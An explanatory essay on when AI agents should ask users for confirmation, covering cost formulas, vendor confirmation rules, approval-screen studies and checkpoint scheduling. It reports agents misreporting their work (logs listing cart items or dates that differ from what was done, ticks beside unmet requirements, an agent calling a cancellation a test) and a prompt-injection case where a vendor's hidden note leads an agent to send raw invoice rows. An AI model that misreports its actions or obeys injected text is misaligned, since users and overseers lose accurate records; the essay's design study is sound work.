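If it asks first, the user suffers the loss only when they approve a wrong reading:

c + (1−p)(1−d)L

Suppose the agent reads 95% of requests correctly. An implicit confirmation takes three seconds (0.05 minutes) to read and catches half of the errors, close to RoomLine's 48%. An explicit one takes half a minute, including the interruption, and catches 80%, somewhat below RoomLine's 90%. If the agent books a meeting room for the wrong hour, the mistake takes eight minutes to sort out later, or one minute if the user objects immediately. If it books a flight for the wrong week, the mistake causes a loss equivalent to 200 minutes, or five if the user objects while the airline still allows free cancellation.

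| Expected cost in minutes | Meeting room (L = 8, u = 1) | Flight (L = 200, u = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | **0.40** | **10.00** |
| Confirm implicitly | **0.275** | **5.175** |
| Confirm explicitly | **0.58** | **2.50** |

For the room, implicit confirmation takes the least of the user's time. An explicit question would take more time than it saves by preventing errors, so even booking the room silently would be better. For the flight, an explicit question takes about half as much time as implicit confirmation and a quarter as much as acting silently. If u stays at one minute, acting silently is best for losses below about 3 minutes, implicit confirmation for losses between 3 and 28 minutes, and explicit confirmation for larger losses.

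Implicit confirmation does reasonably well for the flight only because the user can still cancel. If the agent has already done something that nobody can undo, the loss is the same whether or not the user catches the error, so u = L. The formula for implicit confirmation then reduces to c + (1−p)L, which is the expected loss from acting silently plus c for the message. For an irreversible flight booking, that is 10.05 minutes, compared with 10.00 for acting silently. Telling the user afterwards gains nothing, as in Andrew's case. It may still be the honest thing to do, and it helps if someone can limit the damage, but in that case u is smaller than L.

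The timing of the action therefore matters more than the grammar of the sentence. An agent that says "I'm sending this to Maria Lopez at the Madrid office" gives the user a chance to object while u is still small if it holds the message for a minute, but not if it has already sent it.

An explicit question is worth asking, compared with acting silently, when

(1−p)dL > c.

Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, times the chance that the user catches it, times the loss it would cause (L), exceeds the time the question takes. Suppose the agent improves until it reads 99% of requests correctly, with L still at 200 minutes. Acting silently then loses an average of 2.00 minutes per request. Asking loses 0.90 minutes if users catch 80% of the errors, so it is still better. If users catch only 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured, asking loses 2.23 minutes and is worse than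 acting silently. The two options are equal when users catch 25% of errors.

In that case, the designer should look for a way to raise the catch rate or reduce the loss, rather than have the agent go ahead silently. Acting silently and prompting the user both leave the user exposed to nearly all of the expected loss, and the prompt adds half a minute of work. When LookOut couldn't identify a time for a meeting, it reduced the loss by opening the calendar at the relevant week and leaving the rest to the user. An agent can similarly save an email as a draft, or move files to a folder from which the user can recover them.

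The comparison leaves out false rejections and the work of restating a request after a refusal. If users refused 10% of the correct proposals and each refusal wasted two minutes, explicit confirmation would take another 0.19 minutes on average at p = 0.95. That would make it even less attractive for the meeting room but wouldn't change the choice for the flight. The comparison also assumes that d stays the same however many questions the agent asks, which is a more serious simplification. If users pay less attention as the number of questions grows, each unnecessary question makes the necessary ones less effective.

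The formulas also cover only misreadings, not whether the agent has permission to act. Measuring loss in the user's minutes leaves out any loss to the person who was first on the gym's waitlist. A designer could include other people's losses in L and define p as the chance that a fully informed user would approve the action. Even then, permission isn't just another loss to average, because an account's owner may be entitled to decide about a payment even if the agent could predict their answer.

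### How current systems draw the line

The confirmation rules in current agents mostly don't use p. They classify actions by how much harm they can do, whether they are reversible, and whether the user has already given permission.

The comparison suggests why this can work. If a wrong irreversible action means a loss of 200 minutes and users catch 80% of the errors, asking an explicit question is better than acting without asking unless the agent is right more than 99.7% of the time. Few designers could show that their agent is that reliable for a particular kind of request, so they can require a question without estimating p. For an eight-minute loss, the threshold is 92%. An agent could plausibly be above or below that, so the estimate matters a great deal.

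Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build agents, has the simplest arrangement. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the developer turns confirmation on for individual functions, the operations an agent can call. When the agent decides to call one of these functions, the user chooses CONFIRM or DENY, and the function runs only if they confirm. AWS presents this mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The setting doesn't depend on how sure the agent is, and it applies to the whole function, so users would see the same question for a £2 payment and a £2,000 one unless the developer built separate functions for them.

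The benchmark tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" before changing a booking or an order. The agent therefore has to show how it understood the request as well as ask for permission. But because the customers are simulated, a good score is only weak evidence that real customers would notice a wrong detail in the list.

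*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that combines fixed rules with a model's judgment to decide when to ask for the user's approval. Its "action guard" checks every action before the agent carries it out. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without asking, but it needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button is "maybe" irreversible, because a click can open a menu or place an order. For "maybe" actions, a separate LLM judges whether to ask the user.

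OpenAI gives the most detailed list of the four. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software through the screen, has three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user has to take over | the last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent always asks just before acting | deleting data; sending a message; making a payment; changing who can see a file; installing new software |
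| Permission in the original request can be enough | logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; sharing sensitive data for a use the user approved |

The last group depends on whether the user authorized the action, not on how confident the agent is that it understood the request. If the request didn't clearly give permission, the agent has to ask, and it cannot treat text in an email or on a web page as permission. The middle group applies even when the user explicitly asked for the action. This is reasonable for a message, because the user hasn't seen what the agent wrote. Taking over goes further than explicit confirmation because the user performs the action, so safety no longer depends on whether they read a prompt.

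Microsoft's Magentic-UI always requires approval before uploading a file, while OpenAI's guide doesn't require it if the user has already allowed the upload. Both positions are defensible. Users can't be sure of getting a file back from someone else's server, but a user who says "upload my CV to this site" has authorized the upload, and asking again mainly checks that the agent has the right file. An implicit confirmation that names the file and waits a few seconds before uploading would let the user check this with less effort.

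### Whether agents follow their own rules

A confirmation rule helps only if the agent follows it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asked for confirmation 91.0% of the time when it should have. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from the test itself. For the most serious actions, the rates were 100.0% for payments and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

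These figures measure only how often the agent asks for confirmation. The share of errors stopped also depends on how often users notice them. If an agent asks 91% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop 73% of all errors. For payments, the agent asked every time, so the same users would stop 80%. At least in its own tests, OpenAI had therefore more or less solved the agent's half of the problem for payments, and further progress depended on users catching more errors.

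OpenAI also used safeguards that don't rely on confirmation prompts. For example, when ChatGPT agent was working in an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or looked away from the conversation. This makes the user supervise the whole process, which takes far more of their time than answering a question. The company also trained the agent to refuse some high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. In tests, it correctly refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for the older Operator o3.

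Asking too often is also an error, and developers have started to test for it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has separate sections on confirmations during computer use and on avoiding accidental destruction of data. It also includes an evaluation called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI groups with deceptive behaviors because its earlier research found this behavior in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classified it as deceptive. Each needless question also takes up the user's time and may make them less careful with the next one.

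### Fixed lists or the model's judgment

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people, not models, must remain the final authority on what an agent may do. They examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while a task was running. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request without involving the user.

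Wang and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment showing that human approval is more reliable, which seems too strong. Companies may prefer approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they shift responsibility to the user, and Wang and colleagues themselves complain that prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Counting the systems that have prompts also doesn't show how each one determines when to use them. ChatGPT agent's confirmations came from training, so the model had to identify which actions needed one.

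The paper's arguments about the weaknesses of LLM judges are better. A judge compares an action with the user's request, but requests are often too vague to show whether the action is allowed. "Fix this bug" leaves unclear whether the agent may change the database. An attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden text may be able to mislead the judge with the same text. Even without an attacker, a mistake about what an action does is likely to come with a mistake about whether to confirm it. Andrew's agent called the cancellation a test. If it really classified the cancellation that way, it would probably have rated it as harmless and not asked for confirmation.

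A fixed list avoids these problems if ordinary code enforces it, as in Bedrock, where nothing the agent writes can bypass the CONFIRM button. A list in the agent's instructions is weaker. With the prompt wording that OpenAI's guide suggests to developers, for example, the model has to decide whether pressing a particular button counts as "representing the user to a third party". Wang and colleagues say that relying on a model to follow written policies like this is no better than asking it to promise to behave. OpenAI's results for payments suggest that this is an exaggeration, since a well-trained model can follow a clear rule almost without exception. However, those results come from the company's own tests, and a rule about payments is easier to apply than one about representing someone.

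Lists work best for agents with a small number of specific functions. A general-purpose agent may do nearly everything by clicking, typing and running code, so its functions no longer correspond to particular consequences. Suppose such an agent clicks 1,000 buttons, and 20 of those clicks do something irreversible. If each confirmation takes half a minute, confirming every click would take the user more than eight hours. A judge that flagged 19 of the 20 irreversible clicks and 2% of the harmless ones would produce about 39 questions, which would take 20 minutes to answer, but one irreversible click would go through without confirmation. These numbers are invented, but asking about every click would be impractical with any plausible numbers.

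Having a model write the list in advance doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose LLM-generated rules had 71% recall, so nearly three in ten necessary restrictions were missing.

On this evidence, the best arrangement is a short list of expensive or irreversible actions that always need an explicit "yes", enforced by code outside the model wherever the functions are specific enough. The model can ask about other actions that look risky, but it should not be able to take an action off the list because its confidence is high. Magentic-UI comes close to this, although its judge can approve any click without asking the user, including one that places an order. Where an ordinary click can make a payment or delete something, the developer has to give the agent a separate function that requires confirmation, or block the sites where the click could do serious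 harm.

Confidence is still useful for the lower-stakes, reversible actions that make up most of an agent's work. For these, the choice is usually between acting without confirmation and giving a brief implicit one, and a wrong estimate of p wastes a few minutes of the user's time at most. A designer who has logs of past corrections can check how often the agent was right when it reported 90% confidence, and use that figure to set the threshold instead of the reported confidence.

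## What the confirmation shows and what a yes authorizes

When an agent asks for approval, the user has to judge the action from what the prompt shows, which is often too little. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note whose hidden instructions lead it to copy individual invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the prompt looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor, the agent has permission to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. But sending the file would break the user's instruction, because it contains individual invoice rows.

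Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the pending action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. Their example involves an attack, but an agent that misunderstood "summary totals" could create the same file.

### What the user needs to see

To make cumulative violations visible, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

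1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the software is about to do, and check them again if they change after the user's review.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps in one place.
4. Link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and show any gap in the evidence as a gap.

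Quoting the restriction saves the user from remembering it, which matters when the agent has been working for an hour. If the user has changed the instructions in the meantime, the screen should quote the latest version.

The details in a confirmation should come from a record rather than the agent's own account, which can be wrong in the same way as its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used the Magentic-UI prototype to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the conditions for meaningful human oversight, and the agent's own summary doesn't provide one.

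Stating the combined effect is harder than it looks. In the invoice example, the user reads in the ledger that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". But that would also be true of a file that really contained only totals, since totals are calculated from those rows. The user needs to know what the file contains, such as 214 separate invoices instead of 12 totals.

A link to the evidence helps only if the evidence could show that the statement is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. For the invoices, a log entry reading "report.csv created" would be useless as evidence, so the user has to be able to open the file itself.

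### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen, and made 12 decisions about actions an agent proposed, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were benign and half broke the user's restrictions.

The simplest screen had only a short description of the action. The next added the exact values, such as the file and recipient. The third also quoted the user's restriction and included a log of everything the agent had done, in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as this log but organized them around the effect of the pending action. It had no label showing volunteers whether the action broke the restriction.

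| | Short description | Exact values | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Benign requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
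| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 37 from the simplest screen to the ledger, while benign approvals fell by only 7, so people weren't just refusing more of everything. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, since unsafe approvals had already fallen by 27 with the full log. The log added the user's restriction and the agent's history at the same time, so the study can't show which helped more. That would be useful to know because quoting the restriction takes one line, while the history takes up most of the screen.

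The benefit of organizing the information is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may help a great deal or not at all. Its effects on benign approvals (a 1.7-point fall, with an interval from a 10.9-point fall to a 7.5-point rise) and comprehension (a 5.1-point gain) were also uncertain. The clearest difference was that people decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval only just excluded zero.

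In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. People using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 local violations, where the problem was visible in the action itself.

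These volunteers judged prepared scenarios rather than their own invoices, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe, far more than users of a reliable agent would meet. The analysis was exploratory, with no plan registered in advance. The ledger's statements were always correct, so the study could not measure how many people would notice a wrong one.

The ledger stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than the short description did, but took about 17 seconds longer to read. If those rates held in ordinary use and 5% of an agent's proposals were wrong, the extra reading would save more time than it took when an error wastes more than about 18 minutes. If 1% were wrong, an error would have to waste more than about 90 minutes. A full ledger therefore makes sense for sending company data to an outsider, but hardly for booking a meeting room.

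In a separate test without volunteers, the software behind the ledger correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as uncertain because it had too little evidence. When it blocked both flagged and uncertain actions, the number of runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one test agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer benign tasks out of 120. The test used scripted attacks on two small models, and the software had a complete record of the agent's activity. With a partial record, it recognised only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 with a complete record.

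Where software can recognise a violation this reliably, blocking the action makes more sense than asking a person who may approve it. Asking is more useful when the software can't determine whether the user's instruction permits the action. For instance, only the user knows whether "summary totals only" allows a separate total for each supplier, so the agent should ask them that directly in the confirmation.

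### When a clearer display raises false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found less benefit from reorganizing information. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

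The third study compared the original Magentic-UI display with a new one built around the checklist. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers they rejected when using the old one.

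Participants who accepted a wrong answer were, however, more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The sample was small, and the interval for this effect only just excluded zero. The likely cause is that the checklist put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, including those it had not met.

Earlier findings are similar. Hossain and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, and conclude that explanations can make people rely too heavily on a system unless the explanations also make its answers easier to check.

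In their own study, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log, where lower is better. This may differ from the result with the ticks because the ledger gave no verdict and took its facts from recorded events, while the ticks were verdicts based on the agent's own account. But the two studies differed in almost everything else, and the ledger never misled anyone. A ledger with occasional false statements might produce the same misplaced confidence as the ticks.

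It therefore seems wise to reserve ticks for things that ordinary code has verified, and to state what the agent assumed or couldn't find. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Only three of those participants noticed. A label beside the total, such as "Youth price: my estimate, not found on the aquarium's website", would have been hard to miss.

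### Exact values and paraphrases

A paraphrase shows the user how the agent understood the request, while exact values show what the software will do. Each can hide an error that the other would reveal. "Move Friday's meeting with Sam" doesn't specify which Friday or which Sam. A calendar entry's internal ID and a time such as "2026-10-16T14:00Z" identify the meeting precisely, but few users could tell whether they were right. The filename "report.csv" is also exact, but it doesn't show what the file contains.

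It is usually best for code, not the LLM, to turn the exact values into readable text, such as "Friday 16 October, 15:00 your time, with Sam Ortiz". The LLM can still explain why it chose that meeting, as long as the user can tell the explanation from the facts.

In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends that an approval screen show the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the affected records, the money or data at stake and the consequences. This is a good checklist for designers, but giving all six equal prominence makes the important one hard to notice. Values that the agent supplied itself are the most worth putting first, because users never asked for them and are likely to remember them less well than their own requests.

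### What one yes permits

A user who has read everything may still mean less by "yes" than the agent assumes. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Wang, Li and Tian) sets out unusually precise rules for what a yes authorizes. Its system, ACG, is a mediator, software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every action that would change something.

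In ACG, answering a question doesn't give the agent permission to act. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and the airline's policy depends on the reason. The mediator asks for the reason and tells the customer that the answer only supplies context. If the policy allows the cancellation, the customer still has to approve it separately. Without this rule, a customer who answered "change of plans" just to find out whether they could get a refund might have their flight cancelled.

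The mediator, rather than the agent, writes the confirmation. It builds the text from the pending action and current data, and lists every detail of the action and consequences such as a charge or refund. The user must reply with the exact word CONFIRM, which permits that action once. Any other reply continues the conversation.

An approval no longer counts if anything relevant changes before the action runs. ACG enforces this by giving every fact and permission a version number and recording which versions each approval relied on. Suppose a user has set a limit of $100 per ticket for two passengers, and the fare for passenger B rises from $80 to $120. The mediator withholds B's booking until the user explicitly raises the limit for B. The approval for A's booking remains valid because nothing it relied on has changed.

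A yes to an action also doesn't cover a consequence that the user hasn't seen. If someone pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change, they lose $152. The payment details show the certificate and the fare but not the loss, so ACG calculates the loss and asks the user to approve it. When Wang and colleagues removed this requirement, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe action rose from 6 to 18 out of 150.

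Users don't have the authority to approve some actions. ACG blocks any action that breaks one of the business's own rules, even if the user approves it. A similar rule at Andrew's gym would have protected the person at the top of the waitlist even if Andrew had typed CONFIRM.

Wang and colleagues tested ACG on airline and retail tasks with three language models. The agents did something unsafe in 75 of 492 task runs without ACG, and in 8 with it. As in tau-bench, the customers were simulated, so the results don't show whether people would read the confirmations. Developers also have to specify the relevant facts, rules and consequences for every tool, and the screen won't show any consequence they forget.

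Asking for everything again after each change would be simpler, but it uses up the user's patience. Wang and colleagues constructed 936 cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action, and allowed each method at most four requests for missing information or approval. Reusing old approvals without checking for changes led to an unsafe action in 75% of cases. Asking for everything again never did, but it reached the right outcome in only 25% of cases because it ran out of requests. ACG reached the right outcome in 92%, also without an unsafe action. Wang and colleagues designed the cases to stress the system, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often such problems occur in practice.

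"Once" also needs a careful definition, because an agent that loses its connection after submitting a request may not know whether the request went through. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends letting the agent retry an identical request and having the receiving system return the original tracking number instead of creating a second one. The article also warns that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can press the approve button itself.

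Commercial agents may still fall well short of this level of control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for setting permissions for individual users and compares them with five commercial agents. It reports sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

### "Yes, but the later flight"

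People don't always answer a confirmation with a clear yes or no. Suppose an agent proposes a flight to Lisbon at 17:05 for £142, and the user replies, "Yes, but the later flight." They have accepted the destination and date but rejected the time. They haven't seen the price of the later flight or learned that it lands after midnight.

The agent should keep what the user accepted, look up the later flight and ask again with the changes marked: "20:40 instead of 17:05, £168 instead of £142, arriving at 00:25." If there are two later flights, it first has to ask which one. It should not book any flight yet, even though the reply starts with "yes", or start again from the beginning, as the Dutch timetable service did when callers said "no".

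If the user had said, "Yes, but the later flight, if it's under £200," that would settle the price but not the arrival time, because a limit on one detail doesn't give permission for any other.

Other replies are ambiguous because the question was ambiguous. "Looks good" may mean an email is well written, not that the agent should send it now. "Yes" doesn't answer "Should I cancel the old booking or keep it?" An "OK" after a message with two proposals could refer to either. Designers can prevent most of this ambiguity by asking about one action at a time and naming it on the button ("Send this email"), so that the click applies only to that action.

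Requiring the exact word CONFIRM, as ACG does, removes the ambiguity but will irritate people who have just said "go ahead" and meant it. Tests with simulated customers don't show this irritation. A labelled button also removes the ambiguity and takes less effort. In a spoken conversation, a system could reasonably accept "go ahead" straight after a question about a single action, unless the stakes are high enough to justify requiring a more explicit reply.

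The screen should also make it easy to accept part of a proposal and change the rest. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. If the only choices are "Approve" and "Cancel", someone who wants the later flight has to cancel a nearly correct booking or accept the wrong flight.

### Expiry and permission given in advance

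Tsipursky suggests that an approval should become invalid when important details change, and should also expire after a set time, such as five minutes. In his hypothetical example, an employee approves a machinery order with a specified supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address.

The time limit would not have helped in his example, because the order changed after two minutes. Only a check on the details would have stopped it. Expiry protects against changes the software can't see, such as the employee learning from a colleague that the company no longer needs the machine. Five minutes may suit a payment, but it would be too short for an agent waiting overnight for a supplier's reply. It is better for that agent to ask again in the morning than to extend the old approval.

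Banks in the European Union already work under similar rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient when a remote payment needs strong authentication. The resulting code works once, and changing the amount or recipient makes it invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named recipients. The rules don't cover what the payer is buying, so an agent that ordered the wrong shoes from the right shop at the right price would pass the check.

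Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, a user who is present sees the final checkout and approves it on a screen that no LLM controls. The approval contains a cryptographic hash of the checkout, which changes if any detail changes, and the merchant checks that it matches. This can prove which checkout the user approved, but not that they read it.

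If the user will be away, they approve a set of constraints in advance, and the agent may choose any purchase that satisfies them. AP2 recommends giving this permission the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. The agent may not present another such permission until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which prevents it from using the same approval for several purchases.

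The constraints then determine what the user has authorized. A sample message in AP2's *a2a extension* contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", an expiry time and a requirement that the purchase be refundable. It names no shop or product, sets no price limit, and lets the agent buy without showing the user the final cart. Software can't check whether the shoes are cool, though it can check whether they are refundable. Before users sign something like this, they should see the most expensive purchase it would allow. Here, they would see "Any shop, any price, returnable", which would make many people add a limit.

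The EU rules also allow some payments without a new check. In a series of payments with the same amount and recipient, the payer authenticates the first, and the rest can follow automatically. Remote payments of up to €30 can also skip the check, subject to a cap on either their running total (€100) or their number (five in a row). An agent could similarly make small routine purchases without asking each time, with a cap on the total so that they can't add up to a large sum.

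### A poor and a good confirmation

The following confirmations are for the same pending email in the invoice example. The first is the kind of message that an agent might write for itself:

> I've finished reconciling the invoices and everything matches. Shall I go ahead and send the report to your auditor?
>
> [OK] [Cancel]

A user who trusts the agent has no reason to press "Cancel". The message doesn't mention the restriction or what the report contains, and "everything matches" is reassuring but irrelevant to whether the file is safe to send. "Go ahead" could also authorize whatever the agent decides to do next.

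In the second, ordinary code fills in the facts from the pending email and the record of earlier steps:

> Send this email to someone outside your company?
>
> You asked: "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only."
>
> To: Jane Okafor, Hartley Audit (the address you used last year)
>
> Attachment: report.csv, containing 214 separate invoices with supplier names and bank details. It contains no totals. [Open file]
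>
> Source: copied from the invoice spreadsheet after the agent read a vendor's note. [See both steps]
>
> You can't recall this email once it has gone. Your approval covers this email only and expires in 10 minutes.
>
> [Send this email] [Don't send] [Change something]

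## Where to confirm in a task of many steps

The invoice email was the last action in a longer task, and a check at an earlier step might have exposed the problem. A designer can have the user approve a plan before the agent starts, check its work at intervals, check every step, or look only at the result.

Where to confirm matters more in long tasks because small error rates accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and one wrong step spoils the task. It will complete about 74% of ten-step tasks correctly (0.97^10), but only about 40% of thirty-step tasks (0.97^30). To complete 90% of thirty-step tasks correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time.

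This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes. Good agents do repair some, so it may overstate how often slips such as a wrong click ruin the task. But a misreading of the request happens once, at the start, and the agent can then carry out all thirty steps perfectly toward the wrong goal.

| When the user checks | What they can catch | What they are likely to miss |
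|---|---|---|
| Before the start (the plan) | A misread goal, a missing step, an unacceptable method | Wrong values that the agent fills in later |
| At intervals | Errors since the last check, before more work depends on them | Harm done between two checks |
| At every step | A wrong action before it happens | Steps that the agent left out |
| At the end (the result) | Errors and omissions visible in the outcome | Harm already done |

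Checking every step would take the user fifteen minutes in a task with thirty confirmations of half a minute each. It can also miss a violation, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user forbade, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

### A model for spacing the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat deciding when to check as a scheduling problem and look for the schedule that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. In four of the five tasks, participants confirmed only the final result, and seven of the eight disliked this. Six said they were still unsure when to check even when they had the option to take control of the agent's screen.

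The agents' most frequent error was a mismatch between what they logged and what they did. In the travel task, one agent logged that it had clicked July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. A checkpoint that showed only the log would have hidden the wrong date.

Participants handled errors similarly across tasks. They *confirmed* whether the final screen matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by checking the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then *corrected* the agent by telling it how to fix that step, and waited while it *redid* the work from there.

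The model turns this pattern into five quantities, each of which can differ from step to step:

- p, the probability that the agent gets a step right;
- t_confirm, the user's time to judge whether the work so far is right;
- t_diagnose, the user's time to inspect one step while looking for the error;
- t_correct, the user's time to explain the correction;
- t_redo, the agent's time to repeat one step.

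Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. Let V(j) be the expected time still needed after step j under the best schedule. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time from step i onwards is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + Σ P(m is the first wrong step) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

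where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. A later check means fewer confirmations, but more steps to search and redo when something goes wrong. The model always puts a check after the final step, then works backwards and finds the best next checkpoint from each earlier position.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task whose steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. They leave out t_correct, because somebody has to correct every error whenever the checks occur. The best schedule has one check after step 2 and another after step 5. Applying the formula to the first check gives three cases:

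| What the user finds after step 2 | Probability | Expected time from there |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 3.2 for the rest of the task |
| Step 1 is wrong | 30% | 1 to inspect, 2 to redo, 7.5 from the start = 10.5 |
| Step 2 is wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | 2 to inspect, 1 to redo, 5.5 from step 1 = 8.5 |

Adding one unit for the confirmation gives 1 + 0.49 × 3.2 + 0.30 × 10.5 + 0.21 × 8.5 = 7.5 units. The total of 7.5 is also used within the calculation, because an error in step 1 sends the user back to the start, where the corrected step can fail again. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. These totals exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

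The early check is useful because the first two steps are the least reliable. In a longer simulation with error-prone steps in the middle, the model placed more checks there. When all steps are about equally reliable, the exact positions matter less. Zhou and colleagues simulated checks at random points and found that, at the best frequency, these took only slightly longer than their own schedule, so a designer who gets the number of checks about right gets most of the benefit.

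### What the model assumes

Zhou and colleagues list four assumptions: the task has clearly right and wrong outputs; the user doesn't know the task well and so has to review the steps in order; an error affects later steps; and once the user has verified a step, everything before it is right.

The last assumption holds only if users notice every error at a checkpoint. In five of the formative study's 40 trials, participants failed to identify an existing error. In three of these, they saw that something had gone wrong in Overcooked but expected the agent to fix it. The other two involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. If a user approves a checkpoint that contains an error, the model marks all the earlier steps as correct, and the user has no reason to search them again when the problem surfaces later. A missed error can therefore take longer to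 find with checkpoints than without.

In the model, the time the agent spends redoing work also counts as the user's time. That is right for a user who sits and watches, but one who answers email in the meantime loses less by waiting and more by being interrupted, and both differences are reasons for fewer checks.

### Testing the schedule

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the model assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. Each participant did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

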